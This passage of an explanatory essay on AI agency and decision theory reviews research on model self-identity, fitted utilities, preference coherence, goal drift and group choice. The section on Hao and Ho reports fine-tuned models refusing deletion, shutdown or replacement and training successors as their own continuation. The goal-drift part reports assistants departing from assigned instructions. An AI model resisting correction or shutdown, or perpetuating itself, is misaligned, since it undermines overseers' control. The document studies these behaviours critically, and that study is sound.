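- Continuity: how often the agent correctly uses information from earlier in a session.
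- Consistency: how often it gives equivalent answers to differently worded versions of a question.
- Persistence: how similar its descriptions of itself and its goals are from one session to the next.
- Recovery: how far it returns to its original state after something has disturbed it.

To score recovery, a researcher measures numerically how much the agent's later descriptions of itself differ in meaning from its original one. If a misleading prompt moves the description to a distance of 0.5 from the original and a correction brings it back to 0.1, the recovery score is 1 − 0.1/0.5, or 0.8.

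A weakness of the persistence score is that it doesn't measure the absolute size of an agent's changes, because it divides the distance between neighbouring sessions by the largest distance between any two sessions. Suppose an agent's description moves by 0.01 between the first and second sessions, and by another 0.01 in the same direction before the third. The largest distance is 0.02, so the score is about 0.5. An agent that moved by 0.4 each time would get almost the same score, although it had changed forty times as much.

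These measures also can't show which thing is the agent. To compare three sessions, Perrier and Bennett must first decide that the sessions belong together, which they do by starting each one from the same instructions or from a saved state. Several of the measures rely on what the agent says about itself, and developers can change that with a little training.

### Training a model to identify with something else

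Hao and Ho did this with five models whose weights are publicly available, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-31B. They trained a separate version of each model to adopt each of the five self-conceptions in the table about deletion, which gave them 25 versions to compare with the five originals.

Each version learned from 1,200 short questions and answers about what "I" refers to, what would count as the same "I", and when it would end. In the text for the weights versions, for example, "I" referred to a particular set of trained numbers, any copy of those numbers was the same "I", and it would end when no copy existed. The text was purely declarative, and Hao and Ho used another model to check that it expressed no preferences, intentions or value judgments and made no claims about consciousness.

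They then asked each version to approve or decline a proposal to end one attribute, such as replacing its weights and deleting every copy of the old ones. Each proposal said the alternative would meet the team's requirements equally well. Hao and Ho put each proposal to each version 64 times. The table averages the refusal rates they list for the five models, excluding undecided replies.

| Proposal | Original models | Versions that identify with this attribute | Average of the other four kinds of version |
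|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| End the running process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| End the model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Replace the goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Replace the preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

Hao and Ho's figures for each model show that refusals rose from the original models by about 18, 32 and 43 percentage points for the first three attributes in the table, stayed the same for goals and fell by 6 points for preferences. Hao and Ho also report increases of 45, 52, 27, 8 and 24 points, in the same order, and describe them as changes from the originals, which their figures for each model don't support. These increases are close to the gaps between the table's last two columns, so they seem to compare each kind of version with the other four.

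The training still had a selective effect, since each kind of version protected its own attribute more than the other versions did on average. For preferences, this was because the other versions became more willing to give them up. The effect was weak for goals. The weights and family versions refused to give up their goal less often than the originals (52% and 33%), but the running-process and preference versions refused more often (85% and 76%), even more often than the goal versions. Some comparisons with the originals are also unreliable. For example, the original gpt-oss reached a decision about deleting its weights in only 9 of 64 replies.

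Defining where "I" ends doesn't give an agent a reason to avoid that end. When a version refuses to give up its weights, the reason presumably comes from its earlier training, which would have included many stories about people and machines that wanted to survive. If so, the new training changed what counts as survival but not the preference for surviving, as in the example where the agent valued its survival at 10.

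### Copies and successors

Weights, goals, preferences and families can exist in several places at once, but a particular running process can't. Hao and Ho therefore told each version about a separate deployment exactly like its own and asked whether that deployment was "you, or a different individual". They also asked it to approve being shut down and replaced, either by this copy or by an unrelated model, and to approve making an extra copy of itself with no practical benefit.

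| Version | Calls the copy "me" | Accepts replacement by the copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model | Approves an extra copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

The results in the first column are the least surprising, because the weights versions had learned that any copy of their weights was them and only had to apply that definition to a new example. The family versions usually classified the copy as another member of the same family, which Hao and Ho counted as "not me".

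The answers about replacement are more informative, because the training text never mentioned approving or refusing anything. The weights versions often refused to let every copy of their weights disappear, but usually accepted being shut down if an identical copy kept running. The versions that identified with one process nearly always refused both, since that process would end in either case. We would expect this pattern from agents that want to survive but disagree about what counts as survival.

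The results on extra copies are less consistent. Average approval rose, but Gemma's fell from 69% in the original to between 3% and 12% in the trained versions. The average increase also looks larger because the original gpt-oss mostly declined to answer, and Hao and Ho counted that as not approving. Approval for copying an unrelated model rose too, from 0% to between 13% and 29%, so the training seems to have made most of the models more likely to approve copying in general.

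In another scenario, the model is building a more capable successor and decides how to train it. The original models chose 96% of the time to make it a separate individual that follows the operator's instructions. The family, goal and preference versions chose 43% to 48% of the time to train it to see itself as their continuation. The operator in the scenario asks the model to develop the successor autonomously and doesn't say which option to choose, although Hao and Ho describe choosing continuation as going against the operator's instruction.

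Hao and Ho also conclude that the models want to continue themselves through their successors. In a scenario that tested this, the family, goal and preference versions kept their own attribute in the successor at least 94% of the time, but the original models kept their current preferences about as often. When Hao and Ho asked three of the models to configure a successor for an unrelated system, the trained versions made similar choices, so these versions may just favour continuity between any system and its successor.

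### What the chosen answers show

The experiment is good evidence that a small amount of declarative text can change which option a model picks in a described situation, even if the text doesn't mention the choice. The effect on replacement appeared in several different models, so it probably isn't an accident of one model. But Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

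An answer about a described scenario is weaker evidence of what a system would do. No version had access to tools or to its own weights, and none tried to prevent a deletion or make a copy. People's hypothetical choices can differ from those they make for real money. A model's can also differ because it may continue the text as a character with the stated identity would, and its answer may not reflect anything that guides its actions elsewhere. To test this, researchers could give the same versions a long practical task in which protecting the attribute requires giving something up, and see whether they still protect it.

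The answers also can't show which candidate is really the agent. Versions of the same original model identified with weights, with a goal and with a single process, and they can't all be right about the boundary of the same kind of system. The answers don't show how long such a preference lasts either, because each came from a new conversation with a single question. An instance that refused to give up its weights might not still refuse an hour into its work.

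## Do language models have stable preferences and probabilities?

Hao and Ho asked each model a few questions about its own continuation. Other researchers have had models choose between hundreds of ordinary outcomes to see whether a single utility function fits the choices. Even if one does, the model's preferences could change when someone presents the options differently, fade during a long task, or make no difference to how hard the model works. Researchers have tested these possibilities separately, and models do much better on some tests than on others.

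### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked which the model would prefer. They told the model to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order, because the order can affect the answer.

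A model doesn't always give the same answer, so they used a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. It is a close relative of the random-utility models that economists use for people. If outcome x has mean utility μₓ and variance σₓ², and similarly for y, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose a horse has a mean utility of 1.0 and a variance of 0.64, and a kayak has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.36. The difference in means is 0.8 and the square root is 1, so the probability of choosing the horse is Φ(0.8), or about 0.79. We would expect the model to choose the horse in about 16 of 20 trials.

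Mazeika and colleagues fitted means and variances to some of a model's choices, then used them to predict choices they had left out. The predictions were right 92% of the time for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Preference cycles like the professor's were also rare. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1%. Both measures improved as models became larger and more capable, so Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge with scale.

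They also compared the utility of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, with the average utility of its outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models. However, von Neumann and Morgenstern derive utilities from choices between gambles, whereas these utilities come from how often a model's answers vary. A mismatch could mean that the model doesn't maximise expected utility, or only that the variation in its answers is a poor measure of how strongly it prefers one outcome to another.

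Larger models discounted delayed rewards in a way closer to hyperbolic than to exponential, and hyperbolic discounting is what made Strotz's agent change her mind on day 7. Larger models were also less willing to accept future changes to their preferences, as Omohundro would have expected, though these results come only from answers to questions.

*Utility Engineering* first appeared in February 2025 and covers models from 2023 and 2024. Later researchers have fitted utilities to newer models just as successfully. They disagree with Mazeika and colleagues mainly about what a good fit proves.

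One difficulty is that a model's beliefs about the world could differ from the researcher's. A model that thinks doctors have already cured cancer might give little value to news of a cure, although it cares about cancer as much as anyone. Another difficulty is that the model has to choose. The woman with job offers in Lisbon and Oslo had no preference between them, but she would have named one if someone had made her answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but an agent with a gap in its preferences might always name the same option out of habit. We could look for a gap by improving one option slightly and asking again.

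### Improving an outcome step by step

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) similarly took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, by changing a single property. For example, a treatment might relieve a few symptoms in version 1 and cure the disease in version 7. After checking the order with people and another model, they kept 100 sets.

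They then had each model compare every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. If the model prefers better versions, its rate of choosing the treatment over, say, a new national park should never fall as the treatment improves. Here are two possible results:

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
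| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

In the second row, the model usually chooses version 4 over the park but usually chooses the park over version 5. If it also chooses version 5 over version 4 in a direct comparison, its preferences form a cycle: version 5 ≻ version 4 ≻ park ≻ version 5. On average, models chose the better of two versions in about 97% of direct comparisons, but 40.5% of the curves across the 16 model configurations fell at least once.

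Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can turn this off. For the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the share of curves that passed was:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model did worse than the middle one with or without it. Reasoning lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5-Hybrid, from 79.5% to 70.7%. The highest score was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passed 60% of the time without reasoning.

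The two results are compatible, although Ajayi and colleagues conclude that Mazeika and colleagues overstated how coherent models are. Many of the pairs Mazeika and colleagues used contain very different outcomes, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth and a gift of $10, so a rough ranking can predict most choices. Adjacent versions of one outcome differ much less, so inconsistencies are easier to find. Mazeika and colleagues also compared a wide range of models, including some very small ones, so models could still generally improve with scale even if GPT-5.4 doesn't improve steadily from one size to the next.

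The test is also very strict. A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 fails it but doesn't produce a cycle, because the model still prefers both versions to the park. Random variation can also cause falls. If a model's true rates for two adjacent versions were 0.5 and 0.6, and its 20 answers were independent, the better version would score lower about a fifth of the time. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the models to pick their most probable token, and they report that most of the answers were decisive. They also found a statistically reliable trend in over three-quarters of the curves, so models respond to the improvements, though unevenly.

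Even a decisive fall might not be a mistake. An agent with no preference between the treatment and the park could choose version 4 over the park, and the park over version 5, without acting against any preference. Models failed most often on outcomes about religion and personal freedom, and least often on those about human life and other species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest this is because the models learned from text whose writers disagree about religion and freedom. Such disagreement could leave a model with contradictory preferences or with gaps in its preferences, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

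### Reading utilities from token scores

Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, argue that with a language model we can read them directly. Before choosing a token, the model gives each possible token a score, called a logit. The probability of choosing token i is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ)

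where uᵢ is the token's score, the sum runs over all tokens, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If "A" has a score of 2, "B" has a score of 1 and other tokens have negligible probability, the model picks "A" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% of the time at 0.5. This is the same formula as in a standard random-utility model of human choice, with the scores in place of utilities.

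Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, in percent. They read the scores of seven models whose weights are public, and estimated utilities from the answers of five others, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They fitted the function

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

in which a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. Every model turned out to be risk-averse, but β ranged from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to about 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. That difference can change the choice:

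| Portfolio | V if β = 0.003 | V if β = 0.011 |
|---|---|---|
| Return 5, standard deviation 10 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Return 10, standard deviation 30 | 7.0 | −1.0 |

A customer who didn't specify how much risk to take would therefore get the riskier portfolio from one model and the safer one from the other.

Every model always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and all scored between 0.957 and 1 for transitivity except Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 0.857. But the strength of a preference depended on how the options were presented. When Buchanan and Foster offered the same portfolio as both option A and option B, most models strongly favoured one of the labels. On an index where 1 means treating the two labels equally, 9 of the 12 models scored below 0.1.

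Buchanan and Foster consider this bias harmless when the portfolios are identical, because the customer gets the same thing either way. It matters more when one portfolio is slightly better. Suppose its true advantage adds 1 to its score, but being listed first adds 3 to either portfolio's score. The better portfolio then leads by 4 when listed first but trails by 2 when listed second, so in the second case the model usually picks the worse one. Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders to remove the effect, which in this example recovers the true advantage of 1. Averaging is a sensible way to measure an underlying preference, but a customer normally shows the model only one order.

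They also added a third portfolio worse than both others. This should leave the odds between the original two unchanged, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the better portfolio's lead grows from 1 to 3, the odds in its favour rise from about 3:1 to about 20:1. Buchanan and Foster's index, where 1 means no change, would then be 0.24. Gemma 4 averaged only 0.12, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest average, 0.92.

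These failures don't violate the axioms of expected-utility theory as long as the ranking of the two portfolios stays the same, since the axioms don't cover the odds of choosing each option. But they are a problem for anyone who treats the scores as measurements of utility, because a utility function that depends only on each portfolio's return and risk can't change when someone adds a third portfolio. Redescribing each portfolio to include the options beside it would remove the conflict, but we would have to give up the idea that the model has a fixed attitude to return and risk.

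The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a particular β, and its choices closely matched the target. A model's attitude to risk may therefore be stable across many questions but last only until a developer changes the weights.

### Does a preferred outcome make a model work harder?

We might expect someone who says she cares more about saving whales than sparrows to try harder in a competition if the prize is a donation to save whales rather than sparrows. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They first had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, choose between outcomes of four kinds: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices,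 slightly more than for GPT-4o in the earlier study.

The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese to English. The instructions described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for one in the bottom third. Three other models, which were not told which outcome the sponsor would fund, judged which piece of work was better.

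If the promise made no difference, the work for the preferred outcome would win half the time, excluding ties. The table also includes three other comparisons.

| Comparison | Share won by the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, or one ranked low | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort, or no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, or merely "skilled" | 61.2% |
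| Harmful outcome, or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The second rules out two explanations for the first, that the models were already doing their best and that the judges couldn't recognise better work. Offering a preferred outcome was also no better than offering none, so the models weren't just trying hard to save lives of any kind.

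An agent could have real preferences and still not respond to the promise. If working harder would raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, the extra effort is worth a tenth of the outcome's utility, and less if the agent doubts that the sponsor exists. A model trained to do good work for every user might also care much more about following instructions than about which species the sponsor will save. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations from the simpler one that the choices never reflected anything the model would act on.

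Promising harmful outcomes did make the work worse, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. They chose outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, rather than using each model's own ranking. So a promised outcome can affect how well a model works, at least when the model has learned to resist it. The difference between, say, saving people of one nationality and saving people of another had no effect.

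Preferences may have more influence when the behaviour involves choosing between options. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and found that larger models more often named the option with the highest fitted utility. Zhou and Ackerman also mention work by Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. An observer could reasonably use a model's fitted utilities to predict its recommendations, but should not expect it to perform better when offered things it ranks highly.

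### A model's estimate of someone else's preferences

A travel assistant based on a language model has to guess what its customer wants, and its guesses could be inconsistent even if the model's own preferences were consistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, short descriptions of what a customer cared about. For flights, apartments and hotel rooms, they then asked how much the customer would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change for the customer to be indifferent between it and another.

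Suppose a model estimates that a customer would pay up to $200 for a room that costs $150, and up to $260 for one that costs $180. The first room is worth $50 more to the customer than its price and the second $80 more, so the price of the second could rise by $30 before the customer was indifferent between them. If the model answers $70 when asked directly how much that price could rise, no pair of dollar values for the rooms fits all three answers.

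Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times and compared the averages, so that random variation would largely cancel out. They divided the questions into nine groups, by type of item and description of the customer. For five of the six models, no single set of values fitted the averages in any group. For the sixth, this was true of four groups. Even the best-fitting values were typically wrong by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. The answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model.

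This resembles the behaviour of the students who chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Ford and colleagues didn't give their questions to people, so we don't know whether models are less consistent than the customers they are meant to represent. We also can't tell from the results whether a model has stable preferences of its own, since a person with perfectly consistent tastes could make the same mistakes when buying a present for a friend.

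### Can a next-word predictor have coherent credences?

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models can't have coherent probabilities, because of how they produce their answers. Suppose A and B can't both be true. Someone asks a model in three separate conversations how likely A is, how likely B is, and how likely it is that one or the other is true. The model is unsure which of three sets of answers is right:

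| Set of answers | Model's probability | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each set is coherent, since the last figure is the sum of the other two. But a model that always gives its most probable answer will answer 30% for A and 40% for B, the figures in the first set. For "A or B" it will answer 30%, because the second and third sets both contain that figure and have a combined probability of 0.6.

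A bookmaker can exploit these answers. The model will pay $30 for a bet that pays $100 if A is true and $40 for a similar bet on B. It will also sell a $100 bet on "A or B" for $30. It has then paid $70 and received $30. It must pay out on the third bet whatever it wins on the first two, so it loses $40 in every case.

A person who was unsure between the same three sets could average them. Her credence in A would be 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 21%. The same method gives 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which is the sum of the other two. Goldstein argues that choosing the most probable answer to a question differs from averaging over the possible answers, and that in general only averaging keeps the results coherent.

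The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C, and 0.2 each to B ≻ C ≻ A, C ≻ A ≻ B and C ≻ B ≻ A. If it always gives the more probable answer, it chooses A over B, because the rankings that put A ahead of B have a total probability of 0.6. The total is also 0.6 for B over C and for C over A, so its choices form a cycle. If the model instead samples its answers according to their probabilities, it will sometimes contradict itself even when asked the same question twice.

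Whether this must happen depends on Goldstein's assumptions that an ideally rational model's probabilities for answers depend consistently on what the answers mean, and that the model remains unsure which answer is right. A model that predicts tokens could still do the averaging internally and then give nearly all its probability to "21%". Goldstein acknowledges that his argument wouldn't apply to a model whose token probabilities violated his assumptions, but he thinks that training pushes models to remain uncertain and that violating the assumptions may make them less accurate. For preferences, at least, the problem seems smaller in practice than his argument suggests, since both Mazeika and colleagues and Buchanan and Foster found very few cycles.

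Goldstein also allows an exception for a single conversation. If a model's earlier answers in the conversation include 30% for A and 40% for B, it can work out that its answer for "A or B" should be 70%. He therefore thinks a coherent agent may be easier to find in one conversation than in the model as a whole. But this coherence could start from an arbitrary answer, much as the MBA students' bids for wine were orderly but depended on their social security numbers. In another conversation, the model might start with 10% for A and build an equally coherent set of credences around that.

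Another possible reply is that the model has coherent credences internally, whatever its output. Researchers have tried to find them in its token probabilities and in the activity of its network. Goldstein objects that beliefs combine with desires to produce actions, while token probabilities produce an answer without desires. Buchanan and Foster interpret the scores used to compute those probabilities as utilities. Both interpretations fit the formula for choosing tokens, so we can't use it to determine whether a model has beliefs, desires, both or neither.

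Tests of language models' forecasts have found the kind of incoherence Goldstein describes. In 2024, Daniel Paleka and colleagues asked models logically related questions about future events and measured how much a trader could earn from the inconsistencies. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, which suggests that consistency depends partly on ability and is not fixed by the architecture.

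In 2025, Zhonghao He and colleagues reported that many models' forecasts changed predictably as the models reasoned. A model that initially leaned towards an answer tended to become more confident in it, even though reasoning should sometimes have led it to a different answer. This violates Van Fraassen's Reflection principle, which implies that a forecaster who gives an event a 60% probability now should not expect to give it 70%, on average, after more thought. The models in both studies are older than GPT-5.4, so newer ones may do better.

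### Goals over a long task

Retesting a language model after a year, as psychologists do with people, would reveal little about whether its preferences last, because an unchanged checkpoint gives the same probabilities of each answer whenever the same question is asked in a new conversation. Within a conversation, though, the growing context can change what the model does next. Most tests so far have asked each question in a new conversation, so they can't show whether a preference would survive a long task.

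Goal drift is a gradual departure from an assigned goal. Rauno Arike and colleagues measured it in 2025 by having models manage investments in a simulated stock market. They gave each model a goal, then exposed it to pressure to pursue a competing one. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift seemed related to a growing tendency to continue patterns of behaviour already in the context.

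In 2026, Achyutha Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, which mostly resisted the pressure. They then started some of the models partway through the task, with a record of decisions by a weaker model that had already drifted from the original goal. Many of the newer models continued the drift, although their instructions still contained that goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to it.

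In these experiments, someone assigns the model a goal, which may conflict with preferences it already has. Magnus Saebo and colleagues, also in 2026, gave coding assistants instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy. The assistants were more likely to break an instruction that went against those values than one that supported them. A developer would see this as drift, but it could also be a stable preference gradually overcoming an instruction. To tell which, a researcher has to test the model's preferences before the task begins and check whether those preferences predict the direction of the drift.

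Menon and colleagues' result is a particular problem for services that switch models mid-conversation. The new model receives the earlier model's decisions in its context and may treat them as a pattern to continue. Even if each model reliably pursues the assigned goal when tested separately, the goal may be abandoned in a conversation that switches between them.

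## Can a group be a single expected-utility agent?

A conversation that switches between two language models has more than one decision maker, as do households, courts and companies. Yet economists often treat a household or a firm as one agent with one utility function. Whether this is justified depends on how the group combines its members' preferences and beliefs into its own.

### Majority voting can produce a cycle

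Nora, Omar and Petra own a shop together and can rent premises at site A, B or C.

| Partner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | A | B | C |
| Omar | B | C | A |
| Petra | C | A | B |

If they vote on two sites at a time, A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. Each partner has a transitive ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, like those of the professor with three contracts. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

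A landlord could exploit the partners as the dean exploited the professor. Suppose they already rent site A, and he uses the Upfront Money Pump. He first offers to let them pay $20 and keep A, then to swap A for B, then to swap A for C, and he stops once they accept an offer. A majority would accept the last offer and take C. A majority would therefore accept the second offer and take B, to avoid ending up with C. Nora and Petra would rather pay $20 and keep A than end up with B, so the partners accept the first offer. All three would have preferred to keep A without paying.

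If each partner is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, three partners will have a cycle in only 12 of 216 cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, cycles become more likely under this assumption as voters and options are added, but even small departures from it can make them much rarer. There is no cycle if the options lie on a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every other option.

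### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better than majority voting. In 1951 he considered rules that turn the members' rankings into a ranking for the group, and set five conditions, given here in their usual modern form:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of complete and transitive rankings the members might have.
- Ordering: the group's ranking is always complete and transitive.
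- Weak Pareto principle: if every member strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no member's strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five when there are at least three options. Majority voting fails only the ordering condition.

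Most voting systems with three or more options fail the independence condition, which is different from the condition of the same name that researchers have applied to language models. Under a method called the Borda count, each partner gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second and 1 to their third. Each site gets 6 points. If Omar then changes his ranking to B, A, C, site A gets 7 points and B still has 6. The group now prefers A to B, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

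A group that uses the Borda count has a complete and transitive ranking of any fixed list of options. But Omar has a reason to misreport his ranking, and the order of two sites can change when a third becomes available. Arrow's theorem also concerns rules that must work for every possible group. The members of a particular group may agree closely enough for majority voting to give them a transitive ranking for years.

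### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Arrow's rules use only the order in which members rank the options, so they can't reflect how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method provides more information because it measures utilities by how people rank gambles. In 1955, John Harsanyi used it to prove a much more encouraging theorem.

He assumed that everyone agrees on the chances in each lottery, that each member satisfies the expected-utility axioms, and that the group does too. He added a Pareto condition, that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. It follows that the group's utility for an outcome o is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

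U(o) = θ₁u₁(o) + θ₂u₂(o) + … + θₙuₙ(o)

apart from a constant, which makes no difference to any choice. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, states the result with a Pareto principle that also requires the group to follow its members' shared strict preferences, so that the weights can't be negative.

A small example shows why other formulas fail. Suppose Nora and Omar value three sites like this:

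| Site | Nora | Omar | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If the group's utility for each site were the lower of the two partners' utilities, C would be worth 4, and A and B would each be worth 0. The coin toss would also be worth 0, because its expected utility is the average of the group's utilities for A and B. The group would choose C, although both partners prefer the coin toss. A weighted sum of the partners' utilities, with weights that add up to 1, always gives the coin toss 5 and C 4, so it ranks the coin toss above C, as both partners do.

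The theorem doesn't determine the weights. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* points out that the theorem allows some people to count more than others, and that equal weights need a further assumption. Equal weights would also mean little without a common scale for the partners' utilities. The graduate had the same problem with her present and future selves.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) discuss the economist Amartya Sen's objection that Harsanyi's theorems have little to do with utilitarianism. Utilities that describe how someone ranks gambles may not measure how well off she is, so their sum may not measure total welfare. This matters for ethics, but a group needs only some utility function to count as an expected-utility agent, whether or not that function measures welfare.

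The economist Peter Diamond raised a more relevant objection. Suppose only one partner can take August off, and the group doesn't mind which. By independence, it must also be indifferent between giving August to Nora outright and tossing a coin for it. Many people would prefer the coin toss because it gives Omar a fair chance. A group that cares about fairness in this way may violate independence even if none of its members do.

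The members' own preferences may also be incomplete. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, represent each member by a set of utility functions, as with the woman who had job offers in Lisbon and Oslo. They extend the Pareto principle to cases where some members reserve judgment. Under their principle, for any choice of one function from each member's set, the group has a utility function that is a weighted sum of the chosen functions. The group's preferences can therefore be incomplete too.

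### When members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi assumes that all members of a group accept the same probabilities. Suppose instead that Nora and Omar assign different probabilities to a claim S, and are considering a project whose results depend on whether S is true. Rejecting the project is worth 0 to both.

| | Credence in S | Value if S is true | Value if S is false | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
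| Nora | 0.9 | 1 | −5 | 0.4 |
| Omar | 0.1 | −5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Nora expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. Omar also expects 0.4, because his credences and values are the same as hers with S and not-S swapped, so both approve the project. But if the group averages their credences and their values, it expects −2 and rejects the project. Changing the group's credence wouldn't change this result, since the average value is −2 whether S is true or not. Even if the group adopted Nora's credence of 0.9, it would approve the project only if it gave her values more than eleven-twelfths of the weight.

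Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that the problem is general in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (1979). They assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief its members all share, and never rejects an option in favour of one that every member likes less. The only procedure for combining beliefs that meets these conditions is to always adopt one particular member's beliefs.

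### Should this kind of agreement count?

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that the Pareto principle is at fault. Nora and Omar agree about the project for incompatible reasons, and he sees no need for a group to preserve such agreement. He thinks the objection is especially strong under uncertainty, where people can disagree about both probabilities and utilities and still prefer the same option. A standard example is a duel that both men want to fight because each overestimates his chance of winning. *Philippe Mongin*, an article about his work, gives the example of two countries that both want a war because each is confident of victory.

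The project also resembles a Dutch book. Suppose the values are in dollars. Whether S is true or false, one partner gains $1 and the other loses $5, so together they are certain to lose $4, which a promoter could keep. Neither partner has inconsistent credences, but the promoter can profit from the pair because their credences differ. If they discussed the evidence first and both ended up with a credence of 0.5, each would expect to lose $2 and would reject the project.

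Their agreement might still matter for another reason. People who disagree about a company's prospects trade its shares every day, and we usually let them, even though they can't both be right. In *Weighing goods*, Broome (1991) calls the Pareto principle a hybrid, because it connects what individuals prefer with what is good for everyone. He thinks we should either connect people's preferences with what ought to come about, as democracy does, or connect each person's good with the overall good. Nora and Omar's votes may give them a right to go ahead with the project. But the project can't be good for both of them, so their votes are weak evidence that it is good for the partnership.

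If we set aside spurious agreement, the group can have both credences and utilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler modify the Pareto condition so that, roughly, it applies only when the members agree on the relevant probabilities. They prove that the group's utilities must then be a weighted average of the members' utilities, and its credences a weighted average of the members' credences.

Averaging credences can conflict with conditionalization when the group learns something. Suppose Nora and Omar discover evidence that is four times as likely if S is true as if it is false. If they both conditionalize, Nora's credence rises from 0.9 to 0.973 and Omar's from 0.1 to 0.308, so their average rises from 0.5 to 0.64. But a group that started with a credence of 0.5 and conditionalized on the same evidence would have a credence of 0.8.

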